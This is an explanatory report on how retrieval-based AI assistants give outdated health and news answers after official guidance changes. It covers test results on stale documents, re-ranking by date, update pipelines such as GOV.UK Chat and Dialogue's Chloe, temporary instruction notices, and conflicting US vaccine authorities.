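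From these counts one can estimate how often a search has to return the current document before retrieval does more good than harm. Llama 3.1 70B got 64 of the 87 medical questions right alone, all 87 with the current document, and 6 with the outdated one, assuming that an outdated document never corrected a wrong answer. If the search returns the current document with probability p, retrieval helps when

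87p + 6(1 − p) > 64

which means that p has to be above 72 percent. The same calculation for the two Qwen models gives lower thresholds, because they knew less to begin with:

| Model | Right alone | Right with current document | Right with outdated document | Share of current documents needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51 | 86 | 12 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55 | 87 | 8 | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64 | 87 | 6 | 72% |

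GPT-5.5 kept only 9 of its 83 correct answers, so its threshold would be about 95 percent if the current documents corrected its few mistakes. A model that already answers more questions correctly gains less from a current document and loses more from an old one. An index that is current 80 percent of the time, as in the example of monthly visits, would improve Llama 3.1 70B's answers to questions like these but make GPT-5.5's worse.

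The calculation doesn't apply to the first days after a change. On April 4, 2020, no model could have learned the new mask advice from its training data, so an old page could only have confirmed an answer that was already wrong. Old pages start to displace correct answers months later, when newer models have learned the change but the pages are still online. An operator whose tests showed that retrieval helped during the emergency could therefore find that the same system did harm a year later.

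### An end date is more useful than a publication date

Every outdated document in these tests carried a year, but a year doesn't tell a reader whether the advice still applies. Ahmed and colleagues examined this separately with 50 changes for which official sources clearly established when the old advice had ended. They gave a model the same old document and the same question twice, changing only the date on which someone was supposedly asking. On one date the advice still applied, and on the other it had ended. Their second measure is

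applicability gap = share of old answers while the advice applied − share of old answers after it ended

A model that always switched at the right time would score 1, and one that ignored the date would score 0. A repeat of the test included the end of the old advice in the prompt, as either a sentence or a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
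| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The two larger models switched from the old answer to the current one in 6 and 7 of the 50 cases when given only dates, and both switched in all 50 when the end date was in a table.

Ahmed and colleagues are a little harsh in taking the poor results with dates alone as a sign that models fail to act on ordinary dates. A person who read a mask leaflet dated March 2020 and learned that today was April 4 could not work out that the advice had ended the day before unless they already knew or someone told them. The models may have learned of some of these changes in training, so their low scores are still a weakness, but the missing information probably explains part of the result.

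Stating the end date turns the problem into a comparison of two dates, and experiments inside the two larger models suggest that the models treated it that way. The researchers copied the numbers a model had computed for the question's date from one version of the prompt into the other, which moved nearly all of the model's preference from one answer to the other. Copying the numbers from around the document's own date had almost no effect. Some of the components that carried the effect also helped the models compare ordinary dates and decide whether a number was above a threshold. These experiments used only 20 questions per model, all chosen because the model already switched its answer as expected.

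A model may follow an outdated document even when it can recognise it as outdated. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded when asked about their status. It also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones, so the result partly reflected a general tendency to call documents superseded. When instructed to follow the outdated documents, it still gave wrong answers to 35 of the 53 questions it had answered correctly without a document. Similarly, Ouyang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B often gave wrong answers even when it had identified the outdated information as outdated.

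If an index stored the CDC's old mask advice with the label "applied until April 3, 2020", a large model could probably use the label. A small model might not, so the operator would do better to keep the expired page away from the model.

### Ranking by date

One way to do that is to re-rank the search results, which means scoring them a second time before the model sees them. Ahmed and colleagues tried a fixed rule that takes the four best matches and gives each document the score

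0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the document states that it replaces earlier advice

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest. Suppose those years are 2019 and 2021, and a page from 2019 has a similarity of 0.9 while its 2021 replacement has a similarity of 0.8. Ordinary search would put the old page first. Under the rule, the old page scores 0.45 and the replacement scores 0.90, or 1.00 if it mentions the change.

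The researchers tested the rule with one current and two outdated documents for each question. When the dates were correct, it lowered the poisoning rate in all four comparisons:

| Field and model | Ordinary search | Re-ranked by date |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5 7B | 60.9% | 56.3% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% |

The gains ranged from 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, and the smallest could be due to chance. More than half of the correct answers were still lost after re-ranking. Without dates, three of the four comparisons improved by 1 to 4 points and the fourth got slightly worse. With wrong dates, the rule never chose the current document, so it did worse than ordinary search.

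Web pages can easily get the wrong date. If a hospital moves its website to a new system in 2022, every page may get a 2022 date, including a mask leaflet from March 2020. A rule that ranks newer documents higher would then put that leaflet above the guidance that replaced it. Using the date in the leaflet's text would be safer than using the date the file last changed, but many pages have no date in their text.

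Even with perfect dates, the rule as tested would also not have helped with the mask reversal, because it uses only the year and the CDC's old and new advice both date from 2020. The agency's August and September pages on testing are also both from that year. A version for emergencies would need to use the day, and sometimes the hour.

Even with exact publication times, a rule that favours the newest document would have ranked the aerosol draft that the CDC posted by mistake too highly. It could also do the same with a newspaper article from this morning that repeats last month's advice.

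Recording which document replaces which avoids some of these errors. *VersionRAG* (2025) links the versions of each document in a graph and takes them into account when searching. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that VersionRAG correctly answered 90 percent of a set of questions about documents with several versions, compared with 58 percent for ordinary retrieval. This approach suits a collection that one organisation maintains, such as a hospital's own protocols. It's harder to use on the open web, where the school that copied the CDC's March advice is unlikely to have recorded which version it copied.

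The documents in *Stale-Document Poisoning* are single recommendations with a year attached, but real guidance pages are longer and may include reasons, exceptions or a notice that the page is out of date. In the main test, the model also saw only the outdated document, whereas a working assistant usually retrieves several. An automatic judge marked the main test's answers and agreed with human labels on 185 of 200. These limits don't cast doubt on the basic finding, but a deployed assistant could have a much higher or lower error rate.

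### Outdated answers from assistants that search

The best evidence about working products comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent, a significant sourcing problem in 31 percent, and a significant accuracy problem in 20 percent.

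The study lists outdated information among the most common accuracy problems but doesn't give a separate figure for it. When asked who the Pope was, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis in at least one answer, weeks after he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. ChatGPT also named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after both had left those posts. When asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections, Copilot gave the 2024 results and missed the election held a month before the question.

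In some of these cases, the search had found an old page. When a BBC journalist asked Copilot whether to worry about bird flu, it answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. The article was presumably correct when it appeared and had not changed since, so more frequent crawling would not have prevented the error.

In other cases the assistant had newer information but didn't use it properly. In May 2025, Gemini described Donald Trump's re-election as something that might happen, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. Copilot named Francis as the current Pope and then gave the date of his death.

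The assistants did badly on questions whose answers kept changing. Excluding sourcing problems, 47 percent of answers about the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. Journalists at Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, observed that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one misleading account. During an outbreak, an assistant could similarly combine an old isolation period with a new rule about masks.

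These rates come from questions about news, so they should not be read as error rates for health guidance. The broadcasters had also asked the assistants to use their material where possible, which may sometimes have steered a search towards an old article. The products have also changed since. The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and about six months later significant accuracy problems in its part of the study had fallen from 31 to 25 percent of answers, though the earlier test had used paid versions of some assistants. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, reports in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* that the research team wanted to continue the study on a rolling basis.

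In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began routinely asking major chatbots about claims it was checking, just before it published each article. It identified 39 major errors in the first five months, including cases where chatbots wrongly placed pictures in Iran or Israel. Some chatbots gave the correct answer days later, often citing Full Fact's article, while others kept repeating the error. Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown.

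## Moving a change from the authority to the assistant

An operator who knows which agencies an assistant relies on doesn't have to wait for a search engine to find new advice. The operator can follow each change from the agency's website to the last saved answer, in eight steps:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the change | The agency's pages and announcements | An alert with a time | The new advice is on a page nobody watches |
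| Compare versions | Old and new text | A list of changed sentences | The agency's own summary omits the change |
| Record the replacement | The changed sentences | An end date for the old advice, and a start date and scope for the new | Exceptions drop out |
| Find what it affects | That record | A list of prepared answers, index entries, cache entries and instructions | Some answers rely on the advice without mentioning it |
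| Publish | Approved text | An updated assistant | Someone misses a copy |
| Test | Old and new questions | A pass, or a list of failures | Testers ask only the obvious question |
| Watch live answers | A sample of real conversations | Failures to fix | An old answer looks normal |
| Tell earlier users | A list of who got the old advice | A correction | The users are anonymous |

The later steps depend on the record, though people in a hurry may be tempted to skip it. For the CDC's mask reversal, the record would have included the date the new advice replaced the old (April 3, 2020), the exception for young children, and the unchanged advice on N95s.

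Even a small chatbot can hold many copies of one piece of advice. Vira, a vaccine chatbot from Johns Hopkins University and IBM, matched each question to one of 100 common concerns. Weeks, Sangha and colleagues (2023) report in *Usability and Credibility of a COVID-19 Vaccine Chatbot* that its developers gave it up to four prepared answers for each concern to make it less repetitive. If a change in vaccine advice affected five concerns, someone might have had to edit 20 answers. Ana, a Brazilian telehealth service's chatbot, had 85 question-and-answer pairs and was available through WhatsApp and several websites. Chagas, Pagano and colleagues (2023) write in *Evaluating User Experience With a Chatbot Designed as a Public Health Response* that Ana's scientific basis needed continuous revision.

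### An automated pipeline: GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, automates most of the steps from noticing a change to publishing it. It runs on Anthropic's Claude and answers only from guidance on GOV.UK, the government's website. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) announced its launch in the GOV.UK app on May 14, 2026. The app had 563,000 registered users that week, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 people asked the assistant 26,000 questions in two earlier pilots, on subjects from tax to visas.

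When officials change a page, GOV.UK's publishing system sends out a message, and the assistant's indexing program picks it up. According to the developers' documentation, *govuk-chat*, the program then locks the page's address so that it can't process two versions at once, and checks that the index doesn't already hold a newer one. If officials have withdrawn the page, the program deletes it from the index. Otherwise it divides the page at its headings, compares the pieces with those already in the index, and replaces only the ones that have changed.

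The check for a newer version matters because messages can arrive in the wrong order. *ADR 002*, a design note for GOV.UK's own search engine, gives the example of a document that officials publish twice in quick succession. If the messages arrive in reverse order, the old text could overwrite the new. A draft that an agency posted by mistake and removed a minute later could reappear in the same way.

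The pipeline can still miss a change. If the program hits an error that the developers anticipated, it returns the message to the queue and tries again. It discards the message after any other error, because the developers expect to have to fix the code first. The system reports the error to them, but the index keeps the old text until someone fixes the problem and resends the message.

Restoring a backup can also make a search index out of date, even if the index was correct the day before and no guidance has changed. *Fix out-of-date search indices*, a guide for GOV.UK's developers, explains that when this happens to the website's main search index, staff choose a start and end time and resend every message from that period. If the period is too short, some of the restored pages will stay old.

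*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) lists six qualities that the developers test for, including factual accuracy and "groundedness", which means that an answer strictly follows the pages the search returned. Update delay is not one of the six. An answer that repeats an outdated page is still grounded, so testing for groundedness can't detect an outdated index. The 90 percent accuracy that Civil Service World reports from the service's tests doesn't measure delay either.

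### Chloe

The British government runs both the website and the assistant. Most other operators receive no such messages and have to keep checking an agency's pages. Chloe, a free COVID-19 chatbot for Canadians, relied on such checks. Dialogue, a Montreal company that provides health care online, launched it on March 9, 2020, as public health phone lines were struggling to cope. Two days later, Quebec's line received 16,840 calls, compared with about 6,000 on a typical day.

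Dialogue's medical team chose the official sources, and a program extracted the latest information from them. *Chloe for COVID-19* (Siedlikowski, Noël and colleagues, 2021) reports that the program ran every hour at the peak of the first wave and every four hours once changes slowed. If changes came at random times, the program would have detected them after an average of 30 minutes when it ran hourly and two hours when it ran every four hours.

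Staff still had to monitor the guidance constantly, because it differed between provinces and territories and Chloe adjusted its advice to the user's location. The developers of a Thai chatbot, "COVID-19 Preventable", described managing daily updates as challenging and constant, according to *User Experience of COVID-19 Chatbots* (White, Martin and White, 2022).

From April 28, people could ask Chloe questions in their own words. Dialogue had collected about 4,000 questions and sorted them into 40 groups, each with a prepared answer. The program compared a new question's embedding with each group's average embedding and chose the closest group. If none was close enough, Chloe linked to a page of common questions, and staff noted the question for later training. Because each group shared one answer, correcting that answer corrected the reply to every question matched to the group, however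 it was worded.

A later version gave correct answers to 82 percent of test questions in English and 71 percent in French, so more than a quarter of French questions could have received a wrong answer even if the material was current. Chloe displayed the question it had matched along with the answer, so users would notice if they asked about pets and got an answer about surfaces, but not if they got last week's answer to the right question.

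Dialogue stopped updating Chloe regularly after governments released their own self-assessment tools. That was reasonable for a company that had stepped in to fill a gap, but a chatbot that stays online without updates becomes another source of outdated advice. Shutting it down at that point, or having it send every question to the official tool, would be safer.

### Watson Assistant

IBM sorted topics by how quickly their answers changed. Organisations build their own chatbots on its Watson Assistant platform, and from March 2020 IBM offered help with COVID-19 versions, free for at least 90 days. In *Leveraging conversational technology to answer common COVID-19 questions*, McKillop, South and colleagues (2021) studied 37 institutions, including 24 government agencies, in nine countries. Their chatbots delivered 6,872,021 messages between March 30 and August 10, 2020.

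For important, fairly stable topics, people wrote fixed answers. Two physicians independently reviewed each answer, and a third helped settle disagreements. For topics with reliable sources and fast-changing answers, such as case counts, the chatbot looked up the answer when someone asked. Clinicians and public health experts also reviewed all the topics and answers "biweekly". If that means every two weeks, a fixed answer that became outdated just after a review could have stayed in use for 14 days unless someone noticed sooner.

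The division makes sense, but it requires the operator to predict which answers will change. Case counts obviously would, but a team sorting topics on March 30 might well have given masks a fixed answer, four days before the CDC reversed its advice. Even live lookup could have returned the CDC's mistaken text on aerosols that September.

Conversations averaged between 1.9 and 3.5 exchanges, depending on the type of organisation. McKillop and colleagues, who worked for IBM, take this as a sign that the chatbots could answer most questions efficiently. But conversations are also short when people give up or accept an outdated answer.

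Neither this study nor the one on Chloe measured how often answers were out of date, and little is known about how often this happened with other chatbots of the period. *A Medical Ethics Framework for Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, by Fournier-Tombs and McHardy, cites a review that found 61 chatbots that organisations had deployed in response to COVID-19. *Chatbots and COVID-19*, by Arnold, Purnat and colleagues (2024), introduced a journal's collection of studies on such chatbots and found a clear lack of robust evidence about their effects on health.

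### Testing an update

After the mask reversal, a tester should have checked that the assistant's answer to "Do I need a mask in a shop?" had changed and that its answer to "Should I buy N95s?" had stayed the same. The reversal also raised new questions, such as whether a scarf would do. *A Guide to Chatbots for COVID-19 Screening at Pediatric Health Care Facilities* (Espinoza, Crown and Kulkarni, 2020) advised hospitals to have a small group try to "break" a chatbot before launch. Dialogue had about ten people try its chatbot, Chloe, after each major update.

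Mass General Brigham, a large US hospital group, tested more systematically. In January 2022 it launched a chatbot, based entirely on fixed rules, that told employees when they could return to work. *Implementation of a Web-Based Chatbot to Guide Hospital Employees* (Unlu, Pikcilingis and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developers turned the policy into a flow diagram and listed the outcome for every combination of dates an employee might enter. They had to convert phrases such as "5 days have elapsed from the positive test" into exact dates, which also depended on when symptoms began. They built the first version within a week, but listing the outcomes took a lot of staff time.

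A list of dates and correct outcomes like this one would make a good set of test questions for a language model, though no list can cover everything the model might answer. Staff could reuse most of the list after the next change.

The CDC's own Coronavirus Self-Checker made a serious error while its developers were changing it quickly. The tool asked people about their symptoms and circumstances and advised them whether to seek care. *Engagement With the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Coronavirus Self-Checker* (Shah, Oyegun and colleagues, 2023) analysed 16.7 million completed conversations from March 2020 to April 2021. In 461 of them, someone reported that a sick person's ribs were pulling in with each breath, which the CDC counted as life-threatening, but the tool gave advice from the category "take no action, or stay home and self-monitor".

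All 461 conversations took place between March 30 and April 27, 2020, when the tool was least settled because the developers were repeatedly adjusting it to new guidance. They make up only 0.003 percent of the total, but use of the tool peaked in those weeks, at an average of 338,551 conversations a day.

The developers were more cautious when the CDC changed its guidance on children. They switched off the questions for ages 2 to 17 on June 5, 2020, and restored them on September 10. In those 97 days, the tool sent 218,873 conversations to the CDC's website instead. Switching off a topic prevents wrong answers, but three months is a long time for parents to go without the tool.

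When an assistant varies its answers, one test isn't enough. If Vira's staff had updated three of the four prepared answers on a topic, and the chatbot chose among them at random, a single test would miss the old answer 75 percent of the time, and ten tests would miss it 6 percent of the time. Vira's staff could have read all four answers, but with a language model, testers can only repeat the question many times and in different wordings.

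Even careful testing will miss some questions, so someone also has to monitor live answers. The Government Digital Service monitors GOV.UK Chat automatically and passes possible problems to people for review. To catch old advice, the monitoring program needs a record of what has changed. For example, after the CDC shortened isolation in December 2021, an operator could have searched new answers for "ten days" and had someone read each match, since some patients still needed to isolate for at least that long.

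### Reaching people who got the old advice

By default, Dialogue chose to collect nothing that could identify Chloe's users, including their internet addresses. This protected their privacy, but it also meant the company could not contact someone who had received outdated advice. The exception was people who signed up for a daily health check, which Dialogue added in late May 2020. They gave a first name and phone number and received a text message every day, which could have included a correction.

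GOV.UK Chat can group a signed-in user's questions and answers into a conversation history, according to the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*. The service could therefore technically contact people about old answers, although it would have to search their histories for the subject. It would be less intrusive to show a correction when someone next opens the old conversation.

Conversation history can also affect later answers. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that the assistant uses a person's previous messages as context for new questions, and that clearing them when changing the subject makes answers more accurate. Suppose a similar assistant had told someone on Thursday that they didn't need a mask, and the person returned to the same conversation on Saturday. The model might have received Thursday's advice along with the CDC's new page. An operator could prevent this by starting a new conversation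 for everyone after a reversal in guidance.

### What publishers can do

Agencies could make much of this work easier. GOV.UK pages have a dated list of updates, and readers can sign up for an email when a page changes, so an outside operator doesn't have to rely only on checking the page repeatedly. Each update has to describe what changed, which the CDC's August 2020 note on testing did not do.

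Living guidelines date each version, but in a long document the operator still has to find the recommendation that changed. MAGICapp, a publishing platform that WHO used for its living guideline on COVID-19 treatments, stores each recommendation as a separate entry, with its strength, reasons and supporting evidence. A program can compare an entry with its previous version without first matching paragraphs between the two documents.

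Agencies can also publish the dates between which guidance applies. FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health data, has fields for these dates, for whether a recommendation is a draft, active or retired, and for which document it replaces. Stated end dates helped the larger models in Ahmed and colleagues' tests, but agencies rarely know an end date in advance. The CDC's old mask advice, for example, would still have had no end date on April 1, 2020, and someone at the agency would have had to add one two days later, when the advice changed. Operators therefore need to check old entries for new end dates as well as look for new entries.

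GOV.UK is testing something like the "reusable elements" that Schuchat proposed to the CDC. Government Digital Service's *Testing a new GOV.UK publishing application* (2026) describes how publishers have traditionally found and changed each mention of a fact by hand. A new tool, Content Block Manager, lets them store a fact once and update every page that uses it with one edit, according to *Content blocks*. The tool is still in private beta, so only some publishers can use it.

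Agencies can also share the rules behind their own tools. The CDC released the Self-Checker's decision tree in March 2020 so that others could build similar tools. But Shah and colleagues could not track who had used it or whether those users were keeping their copies up to date. A copy would be safer if it checked the CDC's site for a newer version each day and stopped working if it couldn't reach the site.

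### How long an update takes

Suppose an agency reverses its advice at 9:00 a.m. One operator checks the agency's page every hour, at half past, and has a person approve each change. Another automatically rebuilds its whole index and clears the cache every night, starting at 2:00 a.m. The durations below are invented, except for the ten minutes for indexing, which matches the usual schedule in *When do articles update for AI agents?* by the vendor Atender. Atender's assistants use the old version of an article until the index updates.

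| Stage | Hourly check with approval | Nightly rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Agency announces the reversal | 9:00 a.m. | 9:00 a.m. |
| Program finds the new text | 9:30 a.m. | 2:00 a.m. the next day |
| Program lists the changes and affected answers | 9:45 a.m. | Not done |
| Reviewer approves the update | 10:30 a.m. | Not done |
| Index contains the new text | 10:40 a.m. | 5:00 a.m. |
| Staff finish clearing the cache and testing | 11:00 a.m. | Cache cleared at 5:00 a.m., no tests |
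| Update delay | 2 hours | 20 hours |

If 20,000 people ask about the change at an even rate over 24 hours, the first operator gives about 1,670 old answers and the second about 16,700. If the second operator forgets to clear a 24-hour cache, some people could get old answers for almost another day.

The advantage depends on having a reviewer at work. If the agency announces the reversal at 9:00 p.m. and the reviewer starts at 8:00 a.m., the first operator finishes at 9:15 a.m., more than 12 hours later, whereas the nightly rebuild takes only eight hours. The CDC's mask reversal came on a Friday evening, and waiting for a reviewer to return on Monday would have stretched the delay to about 60 hours. Checking the page every ten minutes instead of every hour would save only 25 minutes on average, so paying someone to be on call is a much better use of money.

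Approval can take less than 45 minutes. Erasmus MC, a Dutch hospital, updated a COVID-19 app for its staff 156 times in about 100 days in 2020. *Use of a smartphone app to inform healthcare workers of hospital policy* (Helou, Waltmans–den Breejen and colleagues, 2022) reports that someone approved every update before release, and that the app may have been only several minutes behind the hospital's intranet. The app was a reference tool rather than a chatbot, and approval was probably easier because the hospital was publishing its own policies than it would be for an outside company.

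### When review is worth the wait

Review prevents some wrong answers and causes others, because people keep getting the old advice while they wait. Let w be the hours that review adds, e the chance that it stops a mistaken update, and d the hours that the mistake would otherwise have stayed in use. If questions arrive evenly, review reduces the number of wrong answers when

e × d > w

In the morning example, w is 0.75. If staff would take 24 hours to notice a mistake, review is worthwhile when it stops a mistake in more than about 3 percent of updates. That seems likely for advice with several exceptions. In the evening example, the update waits 11 hours for approval, so review would have to stop a mistake in about 46 percent of updates. An operator with nobody on call would do better to publish at once and review in the morning.

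The formula treats all wrong answers as equally harmful, but telling someone with a life-threatening symptom to stay home is far worse than giving a shopper yesterday's advice on masks. A reviewer should probably be available at any hour to check changes to advice about emergencies or medicine doses, even if mistakes are rare.

This kind of review also can't catch a mistake like the CDC's aerosol draft, because the assistant's new answer would match what the agency had posted. Checking whether the agency meant to post the draft is a separate task.

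### Ten days to correct Grok

One deployed assistant's record suggests that corrections can take much longer than these estimates. On July 21, 2024, President Biden withdrew from the presidential election. Within hours, people were sharing an answer from Grok, the assistant on the social media platform X, that listed nine states as past their ballot deadlines. In fact, all nine could still change the candidates on their ballots. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that Pennsylvania, for example, had until August 27 to give its counties the candidates' names.

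In a letter to Elon Musk, five states' chief election officials wrote that Grok had kept repeating the false answer until July 31 (Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State, 2024). Only paying subscribers could use Grok at the time, but posts of its answer had reached millions of people, according to the officials, and correcting Grok did not change those posts.

The answer had never been true, so the ten days measure how long a known error lasted, not how long it took to update superseded advice. X didn't have to notice a change on an official website or compare versions, and the officials said that it had delayed even after learning that the information was false. Since none of the technical steps should take more than a few hours, most of the ten days probably passed before someone at X decided to act.

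The officials asked X to direct questions about elections to CanIVote.org, as ChatGPT already did. X chose the government's own site, Vote.gov, and told Minnesota's office about the change on August 21 (Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State, *Secretaries of State Welcome Changes to X's AI Search Assistant*, 2024), a month after the first false answers. Fortune (2024) reported that Grok now began its answers on the election with a line directing people to Vote.gov for accurate and current information.

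### A temporary notice in the model's instructions

An operator can give a model a similar notice by adding it to the standing instructions that accompany every question. In the 9:00 a.m. example, a reviewer who saw the list of changes at 9:45 could approve a two-sentence notice by 9:50, more than an hour before the full update was ready. The notice would apply to every new answer immediately, but the cache would still return old answers until someone cleared it.

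The Government Digital Service rules out fixes aimed at specific questions in GOV.UK Chat, because the chatbot covers hundreds of thousands of pages and every improvement has to work across all of them. That is sensible for routine development, since an assistant with 200 notices would be hard to maintain and some would contradict each other. But an exception seems justified when thousands of people are asking about one reversal on the same morning, provided the operator guards against a few predictable problems.

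The notice may conflict with the pages the assistant retrieves. VaxSense, an Italian vaccination assistant described in *Training the public health workforce for generative AI*, has both written instructions and a curated set of documents. If its operator added a notice about a new vaccine schedule but left the old schedule in the documents, the model would receive both. An existing instruction to follow the retrieved documents would make the conflict worse, as it did in Ahmed and colleagues' tests. The operator should remove the old page from the index when adding the notice. Shepard's results suggest the notice should also include the questions people are likely to ask.

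Wording that is too broad, such as "The CDC now recommends masks", can spread the new advice to people it doesn't cover. A better notice for April 3, 2020 might have read:

> If someone in the United States asks "Do I need a mask in public?", answer that since April 3 the CDC has recommended cloth face coverings in places such as grocery stores, except for children under two. The CDC still reserves N95 and surgical masks for health workers. Do not use this notice for questions about other countries or about work in health care.

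Operators may forget to remove the notice. Suppose an operator had added one for the CDC's August 2020 advice on testing. When the agency reversed that advice on September 18, a promptly updated index would have had the new page the same day, but the forgotten notice would still have instructed the model to give the August answer. Each notice should have an expiry date and a named person responsible for it. The system should warn that person before the notice expires, because removing it will bring back the old advice if the full update has failed.

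## Conflicting authorities and false notices

An assistant needs a rule for choosing whose advice to follow, however fast its updates are. Using the newest official page isn't enough, because several bodies can have official standing at once and the newest page is sometimes wrong. The bodies may cover different places or groups, as national agencies did with masks in 2020, or give conflicting advice for the same person. US vaccine advice since 2025 has raised most of these problems, and it has changed too often for an operator to settle them just once.

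### Who sets the US vaccine schedule

The CDC publishes a schedule of vaccines it recommends for children, based on advice from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts. Raymond (2026) reported in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed and replaced all 17 members of the panel. The first date below comes from KFF's *Tracking State Actions on Vaccine Policy and Access* (2025) and the others from Raymond and the Association of Health Care Journalists (2026).

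| Date | Event | Effect on the federal childhood schedule |
|---|---|---|
| May 27, 2025 | Kennedy ends the recommendation of COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and healthy pregnant women | Parents decide on COVID-19 vaccines with a clinician |
| January 5, 2026 | CDC cuts the number of vaccines it recommends for all children | Shorter schedule |
| March 16, 2026 | A federal judge blocks the cut, sets aside votes by Kennedy's panel and bars 13 of its members | Returns to its state before June 2025 |
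| May 29, 2026 | President Trump orders the CDC and ACIP to take lawful steps to update the schedule | None |
| August 10, 2026 | Trump signs an order recommending vaccines against 11 diseases for all children | None |
| October 6, 2026 | An appeals court hears arguments about the 13 members | None |

An assistant that followed the newest official page would have been wrong on August 10. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Delivers Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026) presented the shorter list as a recommendation for all children and left out the March ruling. But only the CDC director can change the schedule, after an open ACIP meeting, as the Association of Health Care Journalists explained to reporters. Two days after the fact sheet, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) told parents that the schedule had not changed. The White House had asked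 a task force to propose changes within 90 days, by November 8.

In October 2026, the older, longer schedule was still in force. The government did not appeal the block on the January cut, so a ruling about the 13 members would not by itself restore the shorter schedule. ACIP had not met since March and had cancelled two meetings, so an assistant waiting for its next recommendation on flu shots could wait a long time. An unchanged page would not mean that experts had reviewed the advice and kept it.

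The phrase "the schedule before June 2025" could mislead an operator. Kennedy changed the COVID-19 advice for healthy children in late May, a few days before that cut-off, so an operator would have to read the court's order to learn whether it left that change in place.

Sources also count the January cut differently. News From The States describes a reduction from 13 routine vaccinations to seven, while the White House compares 18 diseases with 11. One vaccine can protect against several diseases, and the White House's 18 include RSV, a respiratory virus for which babies get an antibody rather than a vaccine. A program comparing the two pages could mistake the different counting methods for a conflict.

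### States, doctors' societies and federal agencies

The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), a society of children's doctors and a plaintiff in the lawsuit, kept its own broader schedule for 2026, according to Medical Economics (2026). *All About the AAP Recommended Immunization Schedule* (American Academy of Pediatrics, 2026), dated a week after the August order, explains that schedule to parents. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that many paediatricians no longer send families to the CDC and that some write their own guidance. A search can return any of these pages.

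States have moved away from federal advice as well. KFF's *State Recommendations for Routine Childhood Vaccines* (2026) counted 28 states in January, including Washington, D.C., that would not follow the new federal recommendations for at least some childhood vaccines. The number not following federal recommendations for any childhood vaccine had risen from nine in September 2025 to 25. In August, KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly separating their policies from federal recommendations. Fourteen states had joined either the Northeast Public Health Collaborative or the West Coast Health Alliance to develop shared recommendations.

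Federal bodies did not always agree with each other either. A healthy 40-year-old who asked about a COVID-19 vaccine on September 20, 2025 would have found several differing positions, all of them current. The FDA had approved the updated vaccines for people under 65 only if they had an underlying condition. ACIP had voted the day before to leave the decision to patients and clinicians, but the CDC had not yet adopted that vote, so its existing recommendation for adults still stood. The western alliance recommended the vaccine for everyone aged six months or older.

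### A disputed page on the CDC's website

Bloomberg Law's *CDC Breaks from Medical Consensus on Vaccine-Autism Link* (2025) reported that on November 19, 2025, the CDC changed its page on vaccines and autism to suggest that vaccines might cause autism. Years of research have found no such link. The new text called the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", as quoted in a formal request for correction by Larson (2025), a researcher in immunology and vaccines.

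The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed on the page with an asterisk. According to a note further down, it remained because of an agreement with the chair of a Senate committee (Axios, 2025). A retrieval system that divides pages into passages could give a model the heading without the note, or the new text without the heading. An assistant could then cite the same CDC page for either of two opposite answers.

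The health department stood by the autism page, whereas the CDC had withdrawn its aerosol draft of September 2020 as a mistake. Alycia Halladay, an autism researcher, told ABC 17 News that department administrators had supplied the autism text and that no CDC scientist had vetted it. An operator who waited for the agency to correct the page might have repeated the new claim for months.

### How assistants have answered

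There is little evidence on what assistants told people after these changes. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes an informal test that a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania published that October, during a large measles outbreak in the state. ChatGPT strongly recommended vaccination and cited the CDC's two-dose recommendation. It also answered that the best evidence shows no link with autism, which conflicted with the CDC's November 2025 text.

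That is a sensible combination, but measles was an easy case. In his August order, Trump still recommended the vaccine and proposed only to split the combined shot for measles, mumps and rubella into three. Questions about hepatitis B or COVID-19, where the schedules had differed, would have been a harder test.

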